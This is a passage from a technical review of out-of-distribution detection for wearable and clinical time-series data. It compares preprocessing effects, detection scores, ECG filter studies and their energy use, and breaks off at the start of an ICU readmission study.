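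The order of sensor readings also limits what developers can borrow from image methods. A photograph of a mole is still valid when flipped left to right. Boyer, Burns and Whyne (2021) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection of Human Activity Recognition with Smartwatch Inertial Sensors* that an exercise performed in reverse is not a valid example of that exercise.

Wearable data also has more missing values than most time series, irregular timing, and different sampling rates for different measurements, according to *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025), which describes a large model trained on such data. A watch might record movement 50 times a second but resting heart rate once a day. Gaps appear when a sensor drops out or the user doesn't wear the device, as Wu (2025) notes in *Toward effective and generalisable machine learning for biosignal time series*.

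Whether a reading is unusual also depends on what the wearer is doing. A heart rate of 140 is typical during a run but strange during sleep. Data from a single activity also vary, and Lu, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *HAROOD*, separate the shifts between people, between body positions, between datasets and over time. Most of what people do in a day matches no activity in the training data, so an activity model that runs all day usually receives OOD inputs. *Exploring the Impact of the NULL Class on In-the-Wild Human Activity Recognition*, which collected smartwatch data from daily life, identifies these irrelevant movements as a main reason why activities are difficult to recognise outside the laboratory.

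Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) describe two further practical problems in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Time-Series Domain*. People can spot an out-of-place photograph but find it hard to judge a signal by eye. Time-series datasets also tend to be small and unbalanced, which makes classifiers less accurate and the OOD scores computed from those classifiers less reliable.

### How preparation can hide a shift

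Before a network can use a recording, software usually cuts it into windows, converts them to a common sampling rate, rescales the values and fills the gaps. Each step removes differences that would interfere with prediction, but some of those differences may be the shift that the detector is designed to find.

Windows can be too short to contain the relevant pattern, as with the 260-millisecond heartbeat windows that left out the gap since the previous beat. When Boyer and colleagues separated shoulder exercises from everyday movement, lengthening the windows from 2 to 10 seconds raised the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour score from 91.8% to 98.2%, probably because a longer window contains several repetitions of an exercise. The same change made almost no difference on a general fitness dataset.

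Resampling can remove a rhythm or replace it with a false one. Suppose a hand shakes five times a second and the software reduces the recording to eight readings a second. At that rate, the data can represent at most four cycles a second. If the software just drops readings, the shaking appears as a false movement of three cycles a second. If it smooths the signal first, as it should, the shaking mostly disappears. Stretching every stride to the same number of readings can similarly hide differences in speed, making a slow walk and a brisk one look identical.

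Normalising each window separately erases changes in amplitude. Suppose a pulse signal has readings of 1, 3, 1, 3, and a loose watch records the same pulse at half the strength, as 1.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2.5. Both windows have a mean of 2, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. Subtracting each window's own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation turns both into −1, 1, −1, 1, so any score computed from these values will be the same for both. If the software instead uses the mean and standard deviation of the training data, say 2 and 1, the loose watch's readings become −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, which preserves the difference in amplitude.

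This loss is sometimes harmless. A prediction model that normalises each window separately gives the same output for both pulses, so the lower amplitude alone can't cause an error. But a weak signal often has other faults. The motion sensor of a watch on a bedside table records mostly electronic noise, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation enlarges that noise to the size of real movement. A developer can guard against this by giving the detector each window's original mean and standard deviation along with the normalised readings.

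Filling gaps in a time series adds values that nobody measured. If a heart rate is 64 before a gap of two readings and 110 after it, linear interpolation fills in 79 and 95, which suggests a smooth climb that may not have happened. Filling a long gap with the person's average makes the missing stretch look unusually normal. Filling it with zeros keeps the gap visible, but the detector may then flag anyone who charges their watch at an unusual hour. It is safer to record which readings are missing and check that pattern separately, so that "watch not worn" and "unfamiliar heart rhythm" remain two different findings.

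### How scores borrowed from images performed

The 2021 smartwatch study by Boyer and colleagues was an early test of whether OOD detection methods designed for images work on movement data. Twenty healthy people wore a smartwatch during supervised shoulder exercises and then for at least three hours of unrelated activity. The exercises were the training data and the other activities were the OOD data. A physiotherapy app has to make this distinction because, if a patient forgets to take off the watch, the app could count housework as exercise.

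The study also used two existing datasets. In one, the OOD data were two further shoulder exercises, and in the other, three fitness activities, including cycling. Boyer and colleagues compared scores from neural networks with nearest-neighbour distances on hand-made features (simple statistics of each sensor channel, such as median, standard deviation and energy). The table gives AUROCs for ten-second windows, and its last three rows all use the same network. OpenMax replaces softmax and adds an "unknown" class.

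| Score | Exercises against daily life | Exercises against other exercises | Fitness activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, hand-made features | 98.2% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, network features | 96.5% | 97.8% | 89.1% |
| OpenMax | 92.2% | 85.0% | 70.8% |
| Confidence | 77.1% | 79.5% | 59.7% |

The networks classified activities more accurately. On the fitness data, Boyer and colleagues report 95.3% accuracy for this network and 87.1% for nearest neighbours on hand-made features. A plausible explanation is that a network learns whatever separates one exercise from another and discards the rest, including much of what separates exercising from washing up. The middle column fits this explanation, since the network's features worked better than the hand-made ones when the OOD inputs were other shoulder exercises.

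The 98.2% was measured under favourable conditions. The participants were healthy and supervised, and patients exercising at home would vary more. The comparison also left out isometric exercises, in which the muscles push without moving the arm, because they were too often confused with everyday activity in preliminary tests. A real physiotherapy programme may well include such exercises.

Four years later, Gungor and colleagues ran a broader test, *TS-OOD*, on 13 datasets, with half the classes in each held out as OOD data. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet), a transformer, and an LSTM, which processes readings in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. They applied eight detection methods to these networks, most of them developed for images. Most of the methods were unreliable, including confidence and the capping of feature values that had helped in the ECG study by Yu and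 colleagues.

The best methods in *TS-OOD* modelled the network's features directly. In the main version, the detector fits a separate PCA to the features of each class and uses the reconstruction error as the OOD score. Gungor and colleagues also tried two other ways of describing each class, and feature modelling outperformed the other methods on all three networks. ResNet gave the best average results and the LSTM clearly the worst. Feature modelling was among the six fastest methods, all of which added less than a quarter of a millisecond per input.

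A classifier's accuracy can give developers a rough warning that detection may fail. Across the datasets, accuracy on familiar classes correlated at 0.89 with the AUROC of feature modelling, so detection tended to fail where classification was poor. For confidence, the correlation was only 0.49.

The ranking of methods in *TS-OOD* may not hold for a particular health product. The datasets include handwriting, road traffic and astronomy, and some are tiny. The epilepsy dataset has 137 training examples in four classes, and holding out half the classes leaves even fewer. Gungor and colleagues didn't include hand-made features, so their results can't confirm or refute the main finding of the smartwatch study.

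### Seasonal ratio scoring

Belkhouja and colleagues designed seasonal ratio scoring specifically for time series. It assumes that every class has a regular pattern, such as the typical shape of a heartbeat, and treats the rest of the window as a remainder. Before release, the developer takes four steps:

1. Join the training windows of one class end to end and extract the shape that recurs from window to window, using a standard technique called STL decomposition. Call this pattern *S*.
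2. Subtract the pattern from each training window *x* to get the remainder, *r* = *x* − *S*.
3. Train two generative networks, one on the windows and one on the remainders. Each estimates how probable its input is, given the class *c*.
4. Compute the ratio *p*(*x* | *c*) / *p*(*r* | *c*) for every training window, and record the mean and standard deviation of the ratios.

For a new window, the detector subtracts the pattern of the class that the prediction model chose and computes the ratio. The OOD score is the ratio's distance from the training mean in either direction, and the detector flags the window if this distance is too large. Belkhouja and colleagues give the example of a runner who trips and falls. The model may still choose "running", but subtracting the running pattern leaves an unusual remainder.

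The theory behind the ratio is weak. Subtracting a fixed pattern shifts the values without changing how probable they are, just as being 15 cm taller than average is exactly as rare as being that height. With perfect estimates, the two probabilities would be equal for every window, familiar or not. The ratio can therefore separate familiar from unfamiliar windows only if the two networks make different errors on unfamiliar data. It can still be useful, but developers have to test it on their own signals because the theory doesn't guarantee that it works.

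Belkhouja and colleagues trained the method on six datasets in turn and used other datasets as OOD data. It had the highest AUROC in 70% of comparisons between datasets of the same kind and 73% of comparisons between different kinds. But its AUROC was only 67% when the training data were ECGs recorded during standing, walking and jumping and the OOD data were ECGs of atrial fibrillation. Another method, likelihood regret, reached 97%, though it needs fresh training for every input, which would be slow on a watch. This comparison is the closest to what a wearable heart monitor does, but it involves only one pair of datasets.

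Those figures are for a version that first aligns each window with the class pattern. Without alignment, subtracting the pattern from a beat that starts slightly late leaves a misleading remainder. An algorithm called dynamic time warping matches moments in the window to moments in the pattern. The software then repeats readings, averages them or shifts the window to improve the fit. On one set of brain recordings, alignment raised the AUROC from 75% to 90% against data of the same kind. Alignment carries the same risk as other preparation, because it may correct a heartbeat's timing when the timing is what makes the heartbeat unfamiliar.

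### CODiT and temporal relations

*CODiT* tests whether a network can identify how a new window has been altered in time. Kaur and colleagues train the network on familiar windows that they have played at double speed, shuffled, reversed, reversed only in the second half, or left unchanged. To identify the alteration, the network must learn how familiar signals normally change over time, so it should make more errors on unfamiliar ones. With the frozen heart-rate sensor, for example, the reversed window is identical to the original, so the network cannot distinguish them.

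The detector scores a new window as follows:

1. It picks one of the alterations at random, applies it and measures the network's error in naming it.
2. It compares this error with the errors on *N* calibration windows, which are familiar windows kept out of training. If *m* of them have an error at least as large, the result is *p* = (*m* + 1) / (*N* + 1).
3. It repeats the process *n* times and multiplies the results to get *t*.
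4. It combines them by Fisher's method: *t* × Σᵢ (−ln *t*)ⁱ / *i*!, with *i* running from 0 to *n* − 1.

A low combined value means the window is unfamiliar, whereas an OOD score is high for unfamiliar windows. The detector flags the window if the value is below a chosen limit, ε (unrelated to the epsilon of differential privacy). Suppose 4 of 99 calibration windows have errors at least as large as the new window's. Then *p* = 5/100 = 0.05. If a second alteration gives 0.10, *t* is 0.005 and the combined value is 0.005 × (1 + 5.30) = 0.03. With ε at 0.05, the detector flags the window, even though neither *p* value alone is below the limit.

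For a single *p*, this procedure keeps the false-flag rate at or below ε if the new window and the calibration windows are independent draws from the same source. Overlapping windows from one person aren't independent, so Kaur and colleagues take one calibration window from each recording. They also warn that the guarantee covers only a single input. A continuous stream would need new calibration data for every window, because reusing the same data can push the rate above ε.

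Combining several results weakens the guarantee further. Fisher's method assumes that the results are independent, but they all come from the same window. A familiar window that is slightly unusual could give a *p* of 0.2 for every alteration. Ten such results combine to about 0.04, so the detector would flag the window at an ε of 0.05. In the extreme case where all ten alterations measure the same property, the false-flag rate would be about 20% instead of 5%. Kaur and colleagues measured the rate on car-driving videos with five alterations, and it matched ε on average. The problem may therefore be small in practice, but a health developer would have to measure the rate again.

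The only health test of *CODiT* in the paper used stride timings from 16 healthy people and 27 patients with Huntington's disease, Parkinson's disease or ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement. Six healthy people supplied the training data, five the calibration data and five the familiar test data. Kaur and colleagues replaced shuffling and reversal with filters that keep either fast or slow changes in the signal, so the test doesn't show how well the original alterations work on walking. With windows of 16 values, the AUROC was 94.2% for Huntington's, 85.4% for Parkinson's and 68.6% for ALS. A simpler detector based on correlations over time scored 77.0%, 74.1% and 78.3%, so it did better only for ALS. With longer windows, *CODiT* was slightly ahead for ALS too. Because the test included only five healthy people, one person with an unusual walk could change any of these figures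 considerably.

### HyperTF and the unit sphere

*HyperTF*, published in May 2026, changes how the classifier itself learns, so a team can't add it to a finished model. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) present it in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It works in four steps:

1. It prepares two views of each window. The time view keeps the readings in order, and the frequency view gives the strength of each rhythm in the window, from slow to fast.
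2. A separate network turns each view into features and rescales them to length 1, which places them on the surface of a sphere with a radius of 1.
3. Every class has a direction on the sphere. Training moves both views of a window towards the direction of its class, and also towards each other.
4. After training, the detector joins the two feature lists and measures their distance from the training data, with either a Mahalanobis or a nearest-neighbour score.

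The time and frequency views complement each other. Reversing a window leaves the strength of every rhythm unchanged, so only the time view can detect it. The frequency view is useful because it changes little when a regular signal starts slightly earlier or later.

For step 3, let *z* be the features of one view and μ(*c*) the direction of class *c*. Their similarity, μ(*c*)·*z*, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 at a right angle. The network converts similarities into probabilities:

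*p*(*c*) = exp(μ(*c*)·*z* / τ) / Σⱼ exp(μ(*j*)·*z* / τ)

where τ is 0.025 and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose two classes point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new window has features (3, 4), which become (0.6, 0.8) after rescaling. The similarities are 0.6 and 0.8, and the formula gives the second class a probability of 99.97%. Yet the window is 37 degrees from that class's direction. If the training windows all lie within 10 degrees of it, a distance score will flag this one, while confidence treats it as a near-certain match.

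In experiments with one version of *HyperTF*, which also trained on unlabelled outside signals, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 98.2% on multichannel near-OOD data. The same network's confidence had an AUROC of 46.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

Lunardi and colleagues used 158 datasets from two public archives, one of single-channel signals and one of multichannel signals. They trained on each dataset in turn and took the OOD inputs from the others in its archive. They counted datasets of the same kind as the training set, such as another collection of human movement, as near-OOD and datasets of a different kind as far-OOD. The table gives the average FPR95 of *HyperTF*, without outside signals, and of two strong competing methods, *KNN+* and *SSD+*, which both train the network to pull examples of the same class together.

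| Method and score | One channel, near-OOD | One channel, far-OOD | Several channels, near-OOD | Several channels, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KNN+*, nearest neighbours | 14.5% | 5.7% | 12.3% | 9.0% |
| *SSD+*, Mahalanobis | 12.9% | 4.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| *HyperTF*, nearest neighbours | 16.8% | 6.0% | 8.6% | 6.0% |
| *HyperTF*, Mahalanobis | 12.9% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 3.3% |

In near-OOD tests, *HyperTF* with the Mahalanobis score clearly beat *SSD+* on signals with several channels (AUROC 97.8% against 93.4%), which suits watches that record movement along three axes. The two methods nearly tied on single-channel signals (93.9% against 93.8%). Plain confidence from an ordinary network scored about 55% on both types of signal. *SSD+* was better in the ECG group of far-OOD tests, with an FPR95 of 7.2% against 10.9% for *HyperTF* on recordings with several channels.

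These figures are probably optimistic because the out-of-distribution data came from entirely different datasets. Lunardi and colleagues stretched or compressed every signal to the length of the training signals so that it would fit the same network. They also dropped surplus channels and copied existing ones to fill any shortage. A two-channel recording given to a model that expects 24 channels becomes the same two signals repeated 12 times, which no real device would produce. A detector could flag the copying without detecting anything unfamiliar about the movement. Lunardi and colleagues prefer testing on other datasets to holding out classes, as Gungor and colleagues did, because other datasets include changes of device and surroundings.

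The frequency view contributes less than the name *HyperTF* suggests. Lunardi and colleagues added their components one at a time on the multichannel archive. Ordinary training with a Mahalanobis score gave a near-OOD FPR95 of 11.2%. Moving to the sphere lowered this to 9.1%, and a new first layer that mixes the channels lowered it to 5.9%. Adding the frequency view and matching it to the time view raised it slightly, to 6.2%, but reduced the far-OOD figure from 3.6% to 3.0%. It also improved results with the nearest-neighbour score on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. A team with little computing power could reasonably try the method without the frequency view first.

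*HyperTF* also classified familiar signals more accurately than the methods it was compared with, so good detection doesn't have to reduce classification accuracy, though the smartwatch study might suggest it does. But the comparison again left out hand-made features. Nearest neighbours on a few statistics per channel take little compute, and a team should check on its own data that a specially trained network beats them.

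### Foundation models for wearable data

A foundation model is a large network that is trained on broad, mostly unlabelled data and then adapted to particular tasks. Gungor and colleagues gave the lack of such models as one reason OOD detection was harder for time series than for images. Developers have begun to build them for time series. *Beyond Sensor Data* reports a foundation model for behavioural data from wearables that improves health predictions. Wu built another, *FORM*, for recordings with gaps and irregular timing, after finding that earlier models mostly assumed clean, regular signals.

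*FORM* learns by hiding parts of a recording and predicting them from the rest. It processes each sensor channel separately, so it can accept data from devices with different numbers of sensors. Wu reports improvements over earlier methods of up to 6.5% when estimating quantities and 3.5% when classifying. These results measure prediction accuracy after adaptation, not whether the model's features separate familiar inputs from OOD ones.

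Better features could improve a distance score, but they don't remove the need for one. A foundation model may have been trained on millions of hours of cycling, while the Parkinson's test built on top of it was trained only on people at rest. Cycling is then OOD for the test, so the detector has to compare new inputs with the data used to train the health prediction, not with everything used to train the foundation model. Training a model to ignore gaps and differences between devices can also remove those differences from its features, just as normalising each window removes amplitude, so a developer who wants to detect a new sensor may need to score the raw signal as well.

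## Running a separate detector before the prediction model

A detector can work independently of the prediction model. In a two-stage system, a separate network called a filter scores each recording first, and the prediction model runs only on the recordings that the filter accepts. The developer trains the filter on the kinds of recording the product is meant to handle, including recordings from patients with known diseases, and doesn't need examples of recordings to reject.

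Running a separate detector first suits models with a single output, for which confidence and energy scores fail, and it avoids running the prediction model on rejected recordings. But the detector has no information about what matters to the prediction. It may reject a recording for an oddity that the model tolerates, as *AiTiALVSD* tolerated most swapped ECG cables, or accept one that differs from the training data only in a detail the model relies on.

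### Deep SVDD

The heart-monitor detector described earlier, which turns each recording into a list of numbers and scores it by its squared distance from a fixed centre, uses deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD). Let φ be the network that produces the list and *c* the centre. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) sets out, training minimises

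(1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖φ(*x*ᵢ) − *c*‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖*W*ₗ‖²

The first term is the average squared distance of the *n* training recordings from the centre. The second discourages large weights *W*ₗ in each layer of the network, and λ sets how strongly. Scoring a new recording takes only one run of the network.

A network could minimise the distances by returning *c* for every input, but then unfamiliar recordings would also score 0. Developers usually prevent this collapse by removing the constants that each layer adds to its output and by restricting the layer's activation function. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) adds a term to the training objective that makes those restrictions unnecessary.

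Deep SVDD can also leave gaps near the centre. Suppose the centre is at (0, 0), and half the familiar heartbeats end up at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), so they all score 1. An unfamiliar beat that lands at (0, 0.5) scores 0.25, so it counts as more familiar than any beat in the training data. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows a trained network with a large empty region of this kind.

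### Autoencoders and other reconstruction methods

An autoencoder compresses a recording into a short code and rebuilds the recording from it. The OOD score is the reconstruction error, which assumes that a network trained on familiar recordings will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. PCA reconstruction is the simplest version, and it rebuilds extreme values perfectly if they lie along its main directions, so they get a low OOD score. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that neural autoencoders can fail in the same way.

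Many autoencoders use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Beyond the training data, these units may stop switching on or off. The network then behaves much like PCA and can accurately reconstruct points far from the training data.

Bouman and Heskes also found the problem in an image network. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched its codes for images that it could rebuild well. One image resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. Another network, trained on 0s and 1s, accurately rebuilt a blend of the two.

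Bouman and Heskes searched for these images deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary unfamiliar inputs go undetected. The problem depended on the network's random starting weights, and sometimes disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next. Bouman and Heskes advise developers to run a similar search on a finished autoencoder before relying on it.

Three other methods also score a recording by how badly a network restores it:

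- A variational autoencoder gives each recording a small cloud of possible codes, and training keeps these clouds close to a standard normal distribution. This organises the codes, but it doesn't guarantee a large error on unfamiliar data.
- Masked reconstruction replaces some readings with random values and trains a network to restore them from the readings on either side. To score a recording, the detector masks each moment in turn and adds up the errors. If the whole recording is abnormal, the surrounding readings are a poor guide to what is missing.
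- A diffusion model learns to remove random noise in steps. The detector adds noise to a new recording, lets the model remove it and compares the result with the original.

The diffusion method must add enough noise to hide an unfamiliar pattern, because the model may otherwise restore it faithfully. But too much noise also hides what was distinctive about a familiar recording, so the restored version may not match the original. The noisy recording is √*a* × *x* + √(1 − *a*) × *noise*, where *x* is the original recording and *a* is the share of its variance that remains. With *a* = 0.64, this is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise.

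### Normalizing flows and likelihood

A normalizing flow estimates how probable a recording is. It learns a reversible function *f* that turns familiar recordings into numbers following a standard normal distribution. The log-likelihood is

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*₀(*f*(*x*)) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

where *p*₀ is the standard normal density and the last term corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes the data. The OOD score is −log *p*(*x*). If resting heart rates have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, *f* is (*x* − 70)/10. A rate of 70 then scores 3.22 and a rate of 100 scores 7.72.

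Thresholding likelihood works as expected with one measurement, but it can fail badly with thousands of pixels. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow on photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. New photographs of the same kind averaged 3.46, while images of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.39. A likelihood threshold would therefore have accepted the house numbers more readily than the photographs. Variational autoencoders and a third type of model had the same problem.

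*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) traced the failure to how flows process images. Many flows repeatedly predict one part of the image from the rest, and they assign a high likelihood when the predictions are accurate. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in any picture, so the flow can predict them without learning what the picture shows. Neighbouring readings in an ECG are also similar, whatever the disease. A flat trace from a detached electrode is especially predictable, so a flow could rate it as highly likely.

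A very high likelihood can also indicate that a window is unfamiliar. Suppose a flow turns each familiar window into 512 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. The squares of these numbers will add up to roughly 512 for nearly every familiar window. A window that became 512 zeros would have a higher density *p*₀ than any familiar window, even though it would be unlike them.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes flagging inputs whose likelihoods are unusually high or unusually low. This fails when the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar inputs fall in the same range, as they did for a flow model trained on celebrity faces and tested on photographs of objects. The test also works best on groups of inputs, and Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs seldom arrive in groups that are all familiar or all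 unfamiliar. Wearables may be an exception, since a loose watch can spoil many consecutive windows of data.

Another remedy accounts for an image's complexity, because simple images tend to get high likelihoods. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) combines a measure of complexity with the likelihood of the transformed numbers, and reports detecting every OOD dataset in its tests. Those datasets were images, so the method still needs testing on health signals.

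### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

The main alternative to a separate filter is to run the prediction model several times and measure how much its predictions vary. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in a network during training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed using it to estimate uncertainty in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Monte Carlo dropout continues the random switching after training, so repeated runs on the same recording give different predictions. A deep ensemble, described in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), uses several networks trained separately from different random starting weights.

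In their November 2026 ECG study, Ibrahim and colleagues computed the disagreement for each diagnosis as

*u* = *h*(average *p*) − average of *h*(*p*), with *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

and added the results. If two runs give a disease probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and *u* is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both runs give 0.5, the average is the same but *u* is 0. The formula thus separates disagreement between runs from a borderline case on which the runs agree. It has an obvious weakness, though. If every run gives an unfamiliar recording the same wrong answer, *u* is also 0.

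These methods need no separate detector, but every run has to finish before the system can reject an input. Thirty runs of dropout take about thirty times as much computation as one prediction, which is a serious problem for a battery-powered heart monitor.

### Which methods detected unfamiliar ECGs

*Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared six filters small enough to run on a wearable's processor. The 2026 study added Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles to the comparison, and also measured energy use.

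Both studies used PTB-XL, a collection of ten-second hospital ECGs from 18,869 patients, and left out one disease category at a time. For noise, they used BUT QDB, which contains 18 long recordings made during daily life. The filters trained on windows where at least the main spike of each heartbeat was reliably visible. A test window counted as noisy if experts had marked at least one second of it as unusable.

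The table gives the best AUROC for each method. The diffusion row comes from the 2025 study because the diffusion models needed too much memory for the processor used in 2026. Hypertrophy is thickening of the heart muscle, and ST/T changes appear in the part of the trace where the heart recovers between beats.

| Method | Hypertrophy | Conduction disorders | ST/T changes | Heart attack | Severe noise |
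|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 78% | 77% | 66% | 67% | 99% |
| Autoencoder | 78% | 65% | 61% | 59% | 99% |
| Variational autoencoder | 78% | 65% | 61% | 58% | 99% |
| Masked reconstruction | 81% | 76% | 66% | 70% | 97% |
| Normalizing flow | 81% | 72% | 67% | 65% | 98% |
| Diffusion (2025) | 76% | 61% | 58% | 52% | 96% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69% | 68% | 74% | 71% | Not tested |
| Deep ensemble | 69% | 68% | 73% | 69% | Not tested |

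In the 2026 study, every filter detected severe noise with an AUROC of about 97% or better, but the AUROC for unseen diseases ranged from 58% to 81%. The filters could reliably catch recordings that nobody could interpret, but would miss many clear recordings of a disease that the classifier had no label for. Even for noise, the evidence is limited because it comes from so few long recordings.

In their 2025 study, Ibrahim and colleagues suggested explanations for some of the failures but didn't test these explanations directly. Autoencoders may have reconstructed the unseen diseases too well, as Bouman and Heskes would predict, and the flow may have relied on local patterns. The noise added in the diffusion model may have left the slow waves of the ECG largely intact, so signs of disease survived the restoration.

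Heart attacks and ST/T changes may also be harder to detect because other diseases can resemble them. Hypertrophy, for example, can alter the ST segment and T wave, so a filter trained on patients with hypertrophy has learned similar shapes. But Monte Carlo dropout detected ST/T changes better than it detected hypertrophy, so the difficulty depends on both the method and the disease.

### Correct decisions and energy

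In a second experiment in their 2026 study, Ibrahim and colleagues combined a Deep SVDD filter with a diagnostic classifier and added noise from moving electrodes to about 16.5% of the PTB-XL recordings. They counted a decision as correct if the system rejected a recording with noise or the unseen disease, or if it accepted a suitable recording and got all four remaining diagnostic labels right.

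Adding the filter raised the share of correct decisions by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points over the same classifier without rejection. In the 2025 study, the gain was up to 21.0 points. The next table gives the 2026 results for a small classifier, with each method at its most accurate threshold. Energy is in millijoules (mJ, thousandths of a joule) per ten-second window.

| Disease left out | Filter and classifier | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
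|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 65.0%, 6.99 mJ | 60.1%, 52.53 mJ | 63.0%, 17.51 mJ |
| Conduction disorders | 65.1%, 6.76 mJ | 60.9%, 52.53 mJ | 63.3%, 17.51 mJ |
| ST/T changes | 61.6%, 5.43 mJ | 62.8%, 52.53 mJ | 62.4%, 8.76 mJ |
| Heart attack | 62.6%, 1.93 mJ | 62.5%, 52.53 mJ | 61.6%, 8.76 mJ |

The three methods made similar numbers of correct decisions, so the filter's clearest advantage was energy. Its expected use per window is

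*E* = *E*_filter + (1 − *r*) × *E*_classifier

where *r* is the share of recordings that the filter rejects. Monte Carlo dropout used 30 runs, so one run of the classifier takes 52.53 / 30 = 1.75 mJ. In the hypertrophy experiment the filter rejected 22% of recordings, and the total of 6.99 mJ implies that the filter itself used about 5.62 mJ. The calculation is then 5.62 + 0.78 × 1.75 = 6.99 mJ.

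By the same measurements, the filter uses more energy than it saves. Running the small classifier on everything would take 1.75 mJ per recording, so rejecting 22% of recordings saves only 0.39 mJ on average, far less than the filter uses. A filter saves energy only if it uses less than *r* × *E*_classifier. A classifier four times as wide takes about 18.4 mJ per run, going by the study's daily totals. With that classifier, the heart-attack system used about 12.6 mJ per window, so its filter saved energy. The hypertrophy system used about 19.9 mJ, so its filter didn't.

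Hardware can also change the ranking. The chip's neural accelerator cut the energy used by one version of Monte Carlo dropout from 52.53 mJ to 3.85 mJ. With a limit of 10 mJ per score on the accelerator, dropout's average AUROC across the four diseases was 70.3%, compared with 70.0% for Deep SVDD. Without the accelerator, dropout with the wide classifier took 41 to 61 seconds to process each ten-second window, too slow to keep up with a live recording.

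The accuracy figures are optimistic, mainly because Ibrahim and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test set. They tried a range of rejection rates and reported the one that gave the most correct decisions, which a developer can't do without knowing the right answers. In the first experiment, they had also used test results to choose the filters and the other methods' settings. As they acknowledge, treating every method the same way doesn't guarantee that the ranking would hold on new patients. A fair test needs a threshold chosen on separate data, as the section on choosing a threshold explains.

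The gain also depends on how many unsuitable recordings the test contains. Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of familiar recordings, and a filter rejects 60% of unsuitable recordings and 20% of familiar ones, regardless of whether the classifier would have been right. If 400 of 1,000 recordings are unsuitable, the filter raises the number of correct decisions from 420 to 576. If only 50 are unsuitable, it lowers the number from 665 to 562. A product whose users mostly send good recordings might therefore do worse with a filter tuned to the study's mix of recordings. The measure also counts a correct rejection the same as a correct diagnosis, although the rejected patient still has no answer.

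The energy figures cover the networks but not the sensor, the radio or some of the score calculations. Sending a rejected recording to a clinician would use more energy. The study didn't include methods that estimate uncertainty in a single run. The added noise was artificial, so the system still needs testing on recordings from people wearing a monitor in daily life.

### Rejecting noisy recordings

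Since noise is much easier to detect than unseen disease, a team might use a filter only to check signal quality. Han, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection*, built such a filter with a diffusion model. They turned each ten-second ECG into an image showing the strength of each frequency over time and trained the model on recordings labelled clean. The model restores an image, and the filter scores how closely the result matches the original, so a higher score means a cleaner recording.

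The filter separated clean from unusable recordings in BUT QDB with little overlap. Its score was also related to prediction errors: a classifier that Han and colleagues trained to distinguish atrial fibrillation from a normal rhythm became less accurate as signal quality fell. This is better evidence for rejecting noisy recordings than an AUROC alone, because it shows that noise affected the classifier's predictions. The final version needed only three denoising steps, so diffusion-based filtering doesn't have to be slow.

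The filter barely detected slow drift in the baseline of the trace, probably because the images left out frequencies below 0.5 cycles per second. It can also miss short bursts of noise because the score averages over the whole window. One recording scored 26.4 overall but only 22.1 in the noisy part. Scoring shorter stretches and keeping the worst result would help detect these bursts.

More worryingly, clean ECGs from patients with heart abnormalities scored lower than clean normal ones. With a strict threshold, more sick patients than healthy ones could therefore be rejected and told that their recording was poor. To get rid of mislabelled noise, Han and colleagues had also removed from the training data recordings that the model restored badly. This may have removed some unusual but clean heartbeats too. A developer should compare rejection rates for healthy and sick patients whose recordings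 experts consider equally clear.

### Unfamiliar patients in intensive care

Separate detectors can also score health records. In the intensive-care experiments by Ulmer and colleagues, the two simple methods that had caught corrupted values, one of them an autoencoder, were also best at telling patients in one American database from those in the other. This was an easy test because the two databases hardly overlapped when plotted together, and it doesn't show whether the prediction model is wrong more often on records with high scores.

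Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, examined that question using data from 44,837 patients at three Dutch hospitals. Their models predicted whether a patient leaving intensive care would return or die within seven days. The researchers trained a prediction model and an autoencoder for each hospital, and another pair on combined data from two of the hospitals, OLVG and Maasstad. Data from the third, Amsterdam University Medical Center (Amsterdam UMC), served as the external test set.

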